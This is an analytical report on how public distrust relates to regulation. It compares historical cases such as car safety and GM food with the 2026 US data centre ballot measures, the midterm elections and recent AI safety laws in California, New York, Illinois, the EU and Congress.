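Surveys of individuals offer some support for the model. In a 2006 survey of 28 formerly communist countries, people who distrusted others were 4 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy to a market one, about twice the effect of being unemployed. People who distrusted the government or foreign companies were also more likely to prefer planning.

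The evidence has limits. The relationship between distrust and regulation disappears among poor countries. Finland, Norway and Sweden have high trust but fairly strict employment law. More importantly, counting the steps needed to open a business measures red tape, which often protects existing companies. A country could score high on this measure and still let cigarette companies advertise to children.

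The American political scientist Marc Hetherington reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why Trust Matters* (2005), arguing that falling trust in government had weakened support for government programmes, even among people who agreed with their aims. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time or always fell from about three-quarters in 1964 to about a fifth in 1994. Distrust most reduced support for programmes that asked people to make a sacrifice for someone else. It made white Americans less supportive of programmes to help Black Americans, but had little effect on support for Social Security, the public pension system from which nearly everyone expects to benefit.

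Both claims can be true because they apply under different conditions. Aghion and colleagues' claim should hold when people distrust companies even more than the government and companies appear to bear the cost. Hetherington's should hold when a policy costs the public money or inconveniences them, and they must trust officials to carry it out well. Someone who distrusts both Congress and food companies might support compulsory ingredient labels but oppose a new tax to pay for inspectors.

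The early AI surveys look more like the pattern Aghion and colleagues describe. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, 82% of American voters agreed technology executives couldn't be trusted to regulate the AI industry. Around the same time, 63% of Americans believed government regulators didn't understand new technologies well enough to regulate them, but more people still supported regulating AI than opposed it. Such questions rarely mention anything respondents would have to give up, so they hardly test Hetherington's claim.

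### Cars, modified food and nuclear power

Strong regulation doesn't require much public distrust beforehand, as the history of car safety shows. In the mid-1960s about four in five American households owned a car. Crashes killed about 47,000 people in 1965, but the public mostly blamed bad drivers. That November a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of knowingly selling dangerous designs. General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's personal life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. By September Congress had passed a law requiring the government to set safety standards for new cars. There were no recorded votes against it. The first standards applied from January 1968 and included seat belts and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. It helped campaigners that senators had begun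 investigating car safety before the book came out, and that the industry had little experience of fighting federal safety rules.

Genetically modified (GM) food met similar suspicion in Europe and the United States, with very different results. Imported GM soya arrived in Europe in 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that beef infected with "mad cow disease" had probably killed people. Modified soya made weeding easier for farmers but didn't benefit shoppers, so supermarkets lost little by removing it. The European Union already required approval before sale, and by 1999 its governments had stopped approving new GM crops. They resumed in 2004, under strict rules on labelling and tracing. In polls, around nine in ten Americans wanted labels, but most ate GM ingredients without choosing to. Vermont's labelling law took effect in July 2016, and within the month Congress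 overrode it with a weaker national standard that let companies put the information behind a scannable code. No victims appeared, and in 2016 a committee of the National Academies found no evidence that GM crops on the market were less safe to eat than conventional ones.

Households didn't choose nuclear power either, because they buy whatever electricity the grid supplies. Federal licensing began before the first commercial American reactors, so binding rules didn't depend on public distrust. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, but by August 1980 regulators had adopted much stricter requirements for emergency planning. On Long Island, the county government then refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant, which cost more than $5 billion and never entered commercial operation. Distrust was only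 one reason the industry shrank. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already ended most orders for new reactors before the accident. Within four months of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany's parliament voted to close all of the country's reactors, and the last ones shut in 2023.

### The cases side by side

Years in the table run from the event that made the problem or product widely known: the 1964 report on smoking, the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal for adults on social media, the 2021 Facebook leak for teenagers, the 1997 study of drivers on the phone, Nader's book, the spread of GM crops in 1996, and Three Mile Island. The descriptions of trust, salience and industry strength are rough judgements.

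| Case | Use | Trust | Visible victims | Salience | Enforcer or court route | Industry strength | Years to binding rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, US | About 40% of adults in 1964 | Moderate, later very low | Smokers, then non-smokers | Mostly low | Regulators, state lawsuits | High until the 1990s | 7 for broadcast advertising, 45 for cigarettes themselves | Strong regulation |
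| Social media, US adults | Most adults | Low | Few | Low, with short peaks | Few, because of Section 230 | High | No general federal law after 8 | Mostly apathy |
| Social media, US teenagers | Most teenagers | Low | Children and bereaved parents | High among parents | State lawsuits over design | High | 5 | Strong regulation of Meta |
| Smartphones, US | 91% of adults | Fairly high | Crash victims | Low, higher for schools | Police and schools | High, but rarely threatened | 4 for drivers, almost none for phones | Rules on users |
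| Cars, US | About 80% of households | Fairly high | About 47,000 deaths a year | High in 1966 | New federal regulator | High, but unprepared | Less than 1 | Strong regulation |
| GM food, EU | Little | Low | None | High in the late 1990s | Approval before sale | Low | 3 | Strong regulation |
| GM food, US | Nearly everyone, often unknowingly | Low | None | Mostly low | State law, until Congress overrode it | High | 20 | Weak regulation |
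| Nuclear power, US | Not chosen by households | Low after 1979 | Few | High after accidents | Licensing, local officials | High, then falling | 1 for stricter rules | Strong regulation and backlash |

In these cases, more distrust did not mean stronger regulation. Americans distrusted social media companies and GM food for years and got mostly weak rules. Cars got strong rules faster than anything else in the table, even though people liked them and mostly accepted the companies that made them. Eight cases are too few to measure how much each factor matters, and people remember these cases partly because something dramatic happened in them. But the example of cars is enough to show that strong regulation can come without widespread distrust.

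The most useful comparison is between GM food in Europe and America, because people in both places were suspicious of similar products. European governments only had to withhold approval. American campaigners had to pass new laws about food that was already in the shops, against farmers and manufacturers who depended on it. Doubt alone may be enough to stop a product that needs permission before it can go on sale, but once it is on sale, campaigners usually need proof of harm and somebody who has suffered it.

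Strong regulation correlates best with having an authority that can act without a new law. This is partly true by definition, since strong regulation needs an enforcer. But in most of the successful cases, the power existed before the dispute became serious. European governments could already refuse GM crops, American regulators already licensed reactors, and state attorneys general could already sue over deception. Cars are the exception, because Congress had to create the power.

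Public attention seems to matter most when a legislature has to act. Congress regulated cars while Nader was in the news, but mostly avoided strong tobacco rules during the decades when voters rarely thought about them. Courts and regulators depend less on public attention. The states' tobacco lawsuits and their case against Meta both produced strong rules after Congress had failed to.

Visible victims helped campaigns to regulate cars, tobacco and teenagers' use of social media, though perhaps not by changing public opinion. Culpepper's co-author Taeku Lee told Grossmann that he had expected stories about individual victims to make scandals more persuasive. In his and Culpepper's experiments, such stories had about the same effect as describing what the company had done. Victims' influence may come more from their ability to sue, testify and keep visiting legislators after others have lost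 interest.

Widespread use didn't prevent strong regulation, provided that people could keep using the product much as before. Drivers accepted cars with seat belts, but many were furious when most new 1974 models wouldn't start until the people in the front seats had buckled up. That same year, Congress banned the government from requiring these ignition interlocks but left the other safety standards in place.

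An industry's wealth and connections help it avoid strong rules less than it might seem. Tobacco companies, carmakers and Meta had both, and all eventually had to accept such rules. Their money helped most while nobody could prove what they had known about the harm their products caused, or while they could offer Congress a weaker rule that overrode stricter ones.

Distrust probably affects how people react to a shock more than whether they demand a law without one. Culpepper and Lee compared how people reacted to learning that Exxon's scientists had accurately predicted global warming in the late 1970s, while the company later stressed the uncertainty. In Britain, France and Germany, people who read about it wanted more climate regulation and cared more about climate change. In the United States, Democrats wanted more regulation but Republicans didn't change their minds, and neither group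 came to see climate change as more important. Culpepper's two explanations were that climate change was already a partisan issue in the United States and that Americans had built up less anger at oil companies than Europeans had.

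## What did the 2026 US elections show?

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted against data centres in nearly every local contest about them, and Democrats won control of Congress. The local votes are backlash in the strict sense, because people organised and won the votes. But distrust of AI probably changed few votes for Congress, and none of the local data centre measures concerned the safety of AI models.

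### Forty of 41, or 46 of 47

Ballotpedia counted 40 wins in 41 local contests for the side that wanted to limit data centres (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The pollster Alex Lundry, who built a separate tracker, counted 46 of 47 (Lundry 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*).

The two counts agree on almost everything. Both cover ten states, include 21 measures in Ohio and record one defeat for the restrictive side, in Harwood, North Dakota. Both also include 13 measures on which a yes vote would have helped data centres, all of which voters rejected. If both trackers sorted the measures in the same way, the six extra contests must all be restrictions that voters outside Ohio approved.

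Most of the six are probably in Maine, where Lundry found seven moratoriums. Maine's state government doesn't report the results of local questions, so the tracker's staff collected them from each town, according to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). They had started with Ballotpedia's list and added measures from county election offices and local news. Ballotpedia could easily have missed a few small towns, because it normally covers local measures only in the 100 largest cities, state capitals, California and Virginia (Ballotpedia, *Local ballot measure elections in 2026*). The day after the election, the libertarian magazine Reason reported two defeats among the 41 contests, probably based on an early count.

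Most of the 47 contests weren't close. The restrictive side won a median of about 77% of the vote, and 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast overall. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents forced a vote on the city council's decision to rezone about 546 acres for data centres. About 80% voted to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

These places are not a representative sample of the country. A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents are angry enough to collect signatures or because local officials are worried. Sometimes nobody campaigns for the other side. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, according to *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). Governing reported that the developer had withdrawn in March and that the ban had no formal opposition.

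The movement still grew remarkably fast. In the spring, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five measures for the whole year. Support for restrictions also crossed party lines. Mills reported that Stanford's Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the measures.

### Voters restricted buildings more readily than procedures

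The restrictive side did best when the ballot asked directly about data centres, and worst when it asked about a general procedure. Lundry sorted the measures by type:

| What the measure did | Number of measures | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Set conditions on tax breaks for a very large data centre | 1 | 87% |
| Asked for advice on whether to allow data centres | 10 | 81% |
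| Decided on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Banned data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Paused development | 7 | 74% |
| Banned data centres above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Changed a planning procedure without mentioning data centres | 5 | 51% |

Harwood's measure, one of the five about procedure, would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large industrial projects. About 75% of the 430 voters rejected it. Without Harwood, the average for procedural measures rises to 57%, still well below the others. Sprigg Township, Ohio, could get a say over a data centre planned at an old power plant only by adopting zoning, yet zoning passed with just 53% of 627 ballots.

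Five small contests can't establish a general rule, and the voters in them may have differed from voters elsewhere. Stockton University avoided the second problem by asking New Jersey voters about both distant and nearby data centres. They split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. National polls therefore understate how many people will vote against a data centre when a developer picks a site nearby.

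### How much did AI matter in the vote for Congress?

Pollsters' estimates of how many voters cared about AI or data centres range from 1% to more than half. NBC's exit poll put the share at 56%. Surveys that made people choose a single issue found far less interest, including one that OpenAI paid for and one by the Republican firm Cygnal. Cygnal's head said at the event Mills covered that AI was "literally the bottom option". Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026) also found 1% among 1,500 likely voters in closely contested congressional districts.

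| Poll | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll, November | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot.ai for OpenAI, late October | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| NBC poll, October | AI data centres were the country's most important issue | 3% |
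| Cygnal, after the election | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |
| Navigator Research, May | AI should be Congress's top priority | 1% |

The NBC and AP polls found almost the same share of respondents calling the issue crucial, at 23% and about 25%. NBC's 56% is higher because it also includes the 33% who called the issue a major factor. The AP poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

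The rest of the conflict comes from how many issues people could choose. The voters NBC surveyed could rate every issue as important. Government corruption was crucial or major for 90%, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74%, immigration enforcement for 73%, and AI and data centres for 56%. These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter gave one of the top two ratings to nearly four of the five issues. Someone who rates four issues highly can name only one as the most important, and many voters named the cost of living.

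OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low number, but its money can't explain the 3%, because NBC got the same figure in its own October poll and Navigator Research, which is progressive, got a lower one. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters an open-ended question about which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. Economic issues came first with 29%, and AI wasn't among the issues that at least 4% named.

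Christian Britschgi defended the idea of a "data center election" in Reason. He argued that 3% is a large increase because hardly anyone would have named data centres in 2024. He also argued that voters who worry about data centres because of electricity prices may tell a pollster that their top issue is the cost of living. Both points are fair, but if voters mainly objected to their electricity bills, the election is weaker evidence that they were acting on distrust of AI.

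### The same survey found 57% and 33%

The OpenAI-funded survey also tested how question wording affected answers. TrueDot.ai randomly split its 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It began by asking the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in the second half, 33% reported an influence.

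Because the assignment was random, the two halves should have held much the same views. With about 976 people in each, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than four or five points, so nearly all of the 24-point gap must come from the wording. Out of every 1,000 voters, 240 would say data centres had some influence if asked how much, but not if first asked whether there was any.

The first question assumes that data centres mattered, and a voter who has seen the advertisements may feel that "some" is the reasonable answer. The second lets people say that the issue made no difference. Still, 33% isn't necessarily the true figure, because some people may say no to avoid more questions, and few of us know exactly why we vote as we do.

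NBC's question resembles the first version, since it asked voters to grade the importance of AI and data centres. If it inflated the result in the same proportion, correcting for that would reduce NBC's 56% to about 32%. This is a rough guess, as the questions differed in other ways. But even a third of voters is a lot for an issue that few people had heard of two years earlier.

An issue can also be a factor in someone's vote without changing it. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centres can truthfully call them a major factor and still vote as planned. Lundry cites a CBS exit poll in which 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

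### What the AI industry's money bought

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not give it to candidates. They formed two rival networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the networks' aims and donors.

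Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First's network.

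Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake built up a large fund, attacked candidates who favoured strict rules and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. This can work even when voters don't care about the issue, because legislators who fear a multimillion-dollar campaign against them may avoid the subject.

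The published spending totals differ because they cover different things. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, in both the primaries and the general election. Leading the Future launched with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, and the difference is larger than its share of the $79 million. The rest presumably went on state races, staff and other advertising, unless some of the original $100 million was never paid.

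Even the larger total was small compared with spending on other political advertising about data centres. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) cites figures from the advocacy group Climate Power, which put spending on advertisements that mentioned AI data centres at $311 million. Democrats spent $234 million of this and Republicans $71 million.

The networks mostly avoided close races in the autumn. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. The groups may also have wanted to support candidates who were certain to be in Congress next year. Either way, the number of winners they backed is a poor measure of their influence.

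Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, their largest sum in a competitive general election, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans with support from either network lost. It was a bad year for Republicans, so AI money may have neither helped nor hurt them. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

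### The defeat of Alex Bores

The networks' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the total at $21.3 million rather than about $23 million, which may be partly because the two outlets counted different committees. On either figure, the primary accounted for more than a quarter of all AI super PAC spending on congressional races.

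Bores came second in the primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. A voter who cared only about that issue could have chosen either man, so the result does not show that voters rejected AI safety policy. At least two leading candidates thought the subject worth raising with Democratic voters in Manhattan, which is modest evidence that raising it helps, or at least does no harm, in such a district.

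Bores's allies outspent his opponents by almost two to one, so the race also doesn't show that industry money can reliably defeat supporters of regulation. However, other legislators may conclude that if they write an AI safety law, they can expect an $8 million campaign against them. If that deters them, Leading the Future will have gained something from its spending, even though the winner also favours safety rules.

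### Anger at AI, electricity bills, local control or a national swing

A national swing to the Democrats explains most results in the races for office, and Republicans would probably have done badly even if no data centres had been built. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that voters cared most about the economy and preferred the Democrats on every issue except immigration. Most voters seemed exhausted by President Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

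Several of the winners had nevertheless campaigned hard on the issue. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes hard-line positions on data centres among the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026), and won by about five points.

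These victories don't show that the message worked, since conditions favoured most Democrats in competitive races. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had both become more sceptical of data centres before the election, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won. An analysis that Britschgi mentions found that Democrats whose advertisements featured data centres tended to do worse than other Democrats. He suggests that the issue stopped helping Democrats once Republicans had also turned against data centres. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to run these advertisements. A better test would compare otherwise similar districts with and without them.

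Climate Power claims most directly that data centres affected votes. In its post-election poll by Hart Research, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres in battleground districts, where neither party had led on the issue in August. The group wants the new Congress to make data centres use clean energy, so it benefits if Democrats believe the issue affected votes. Voters who preferred the Democrats on nearly everything would probably also prefer them on data centres.

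Electricity bills explain the local measures better than the swing does, because Republican areas voted for restrictions too. When TrueDot.ai asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texans expected a new local data centre to raise their bill. Lundry argues that a data centre is the one visible part of rising living costs that people can vote against, unlike grocery prices.

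Voters also cared about local control, but most seem to have wanted a particular result more than a better process. In TrueDot.ai's survey, 28% of respondents said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, while 23% cited the facilities themselves. In Ashville, Ohio, about 80% of voters rejected the village's agreement with a company that planned two data centres and a gas plant. But measures on planning procedure did much worse than the bans, although people who mainly wanted a say should have been enthusiastic about public hearings and zoning.

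Shared local worries can also unite people who disagree about almost everything else. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) describes ranchers and environmental groups who share concerns about water, farmland and pollution. Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex in New Mexico, where nearby farmers were worried about drought. A water rights lawyer from a local pecan-farming family was running for county office there as a Republican.

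Anger at AI itself was part of the opposition to data centres, though probably a smaller part than electricity bills. Quinnipiac University asked opponents for their reasons but offered only electricity, water and noise as options. TrueDot.ai added AI's harms to the list, and about one person in seven chose them. Cygnal's focus groups suggest that the feeling is vaguer and more widespread. Participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Persily thinks broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw the facilities. This is plausible, because few people feel so strongly about an ordinary warehouse, but focus groups can't show how many votes that anxiety changed.

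### What the vote means for AI safety policy

Voters would support tougher treatment of AI companies, but few chose a candidate for that reason. After the election, Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In the same polling, 1% said AI had driven their vote. New members of Congress therefore have public support for regulating AI, but most of them didn't win their seats by promising to do so.

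It isn't clear what kind of crackdown voters had in mind. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard less about specific harms from AI than about a world changing too fast and slipping out of people's control. In Michigan he met young union members who feared for careers they had just begun, and he admitted that policymakers had no robust answer for them.

The campaign also gave politicians an easier way to respond than regulating AI models. Climate Power wants technology companies to pay for the power and grid connections they need, run new data centres on clean energy and give communities a meaningful say. Congress could require all of this without regulating the models. AI safety policy might still benefit if the fight makes politicians less afraid of AI companies, but that would not mean voters had asked for safety rules.

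The vote in Harwood suggests that such rules would be hard to campaign for. Safety tests and incident reports are procedures, and most of the procedural measures on data centres passed narrowly or failed, even where residents had a specific project to worry about. A campaign for model testing would have even less to show people than a campaign for zoning, because people cannot see a dangerous model the way they can see a data centre.

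## Has distrust produced AI safety law so far?

Three American states and the European Union have passed AI safety laws. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in early December 2026, and Congress had not passed one. Public distrust probably made these laws easier to sign, but legislators, researchers and some of the AI companies were mainly responsible for passing them.

### The laws on the books

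California, New York and Illinois built their laws on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest models. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. DLA Piper (2026) explains that these developers must publish and follow a safety framework describing how they manage "catastrophic risks". California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

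The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" from 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect employees who report dangers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
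| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Publish and follow a framework; hire an independent auditor every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, guard against theft | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state penalties are small. A company with $5 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in less than two hours, while the EU could fine the same company up to $150 million.

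All four laws are binding and have an enforcer, but the state laws fall short of strong regulation. They hardly change the companies' products or sales practices, because each company writes its own safety framework. A developer that promised very little would find these laws easy to obey. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that even the Illinois audit only checks whether a developer has kept its own promises. Some existing frameworks contain sentences such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find a company in breach of.

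The EU law comes closer to strong regulation because it requires developers to test their models and reduce the risks, regardless of what they have promised. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the law's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but left the timetable for the most capable models unchanged.

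### Who passed them, and what they gave up

California passed its law, SB 53, after a stricter bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to test their largest models and be able to shut them down. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow those recommendations. Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

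New York offers the clearest comparison of a text before and after lobbying. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after its sponsors had agreed to amendments:

| | As the legislature passed it | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
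| Main companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator |

The ban on releasing dangerous models mattered most, because it was the only part that could have kept a product off the market. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that New York's law also lost an audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. The companies weren't responsible for every change, since Hochul wanted New York's law to resemble California's. But California's law was itself the weaker successor to a bill that the industry had fought.

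Illinois then passed the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. Several technology trade groups, including NetChoice, opposed the bill, arguing that there were no certified auditors and no agreed standards to audit against. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of these developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The split in the industry probably helped, because legislators could answer the trade groups by pointing out that companies that would have to pay for the audits supported the bill.

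Voters' distrust of chatbots also had little influence on the European law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. After ChatGPT's release, members of the European Parliament pressed for duties on developers of general-purpose models, while France, Germany and Italy wanted them to regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

None of these laws followed a mass campaign like the ones against data centres. The public mostly just agreed when asked. That agreement still had some value, since a governor who signs an AI safety law can expect most voters to approve if they notice. But Hochul could remove the strongest part of New York's bill without much risk of angering voters.

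### Pre-emption with and without something in return

Illinois could go further than California and New York only because no federal law stopped it. The AI industry and its allies in Washington have tried to change that since 2025, when the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. After a second attempt failed in December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 took effect in January as planned.

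The 2025 proposals would have overridden state laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. The main 2026 proposals offered some federal duties in return.

The change came in June, when Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models (the most capable ones). A day later OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes as "reverse federalism" because it would write state laws into federal law. That same week, representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

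Few groups liked the draft. Some in the industry objected to its audits, while safety advocates thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research group, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for these systems, but opposed passing it without narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan changed the draft after lobbying, which this time made the bill stronger. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would override state rules only on the catastrophic risks it covers. States could still regulate child safety, privacy and consumer protection. According to the Office of Representative Trahan, this answered the main concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that now supports the bill. The penalties also seem to have grown. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described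 a fine of $1 million per violation in the June draft, while the July bill allows up to $1 million a day for each violation.

The FRONTIER Act is the main AI safety bill before Congress. Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier before it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
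| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from models used only inside the company |
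| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Give a licensed outside verifier continuous access to records |

A verifier who decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, its release or its use inside the company. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the secretary needs new findings to renew it. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order. After that, the company can go to court. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $10 million per violation per day.

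This would be strong regulation, since it could take a product off the market. But verifiers would have to judge whether a company has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A developer could argue that a model likely to cure diseases justifies a sizeable chance of disaster, and the summary gives no method for comparing the two. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the remaining pre-emption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced.

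In September, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms as Reuters reported them. Developers would have a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

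In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and the government would have to persuade a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. The model would presumably stay available while the government made its case, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The company, which had supported state safety laws, called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

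President Trump would have to sign any of these bills, or Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He had become more willing to talk about the risks but not accepted binding limits on AI companies.

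### Most AI laws are about other harms

Safety laws make up a small share of American AI law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in their 2025 sessions. Only California and New York enacted laws on severe AI risks that year.

| Subject | Examples of state law | In Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | California, New York and Illinois | Bills only |
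| Children and chatbots | California requires companion chatbots to have a plan for users who mention suicide | House passed parental controls |
| Deepfakes | Nearly every state has some law | Take It Down Act in force |
| Employment | Illinois bars employers from using AI that discriminates | No general law |
| Data centres | Texas makes very large power users pay more towards grid connections | No general law |

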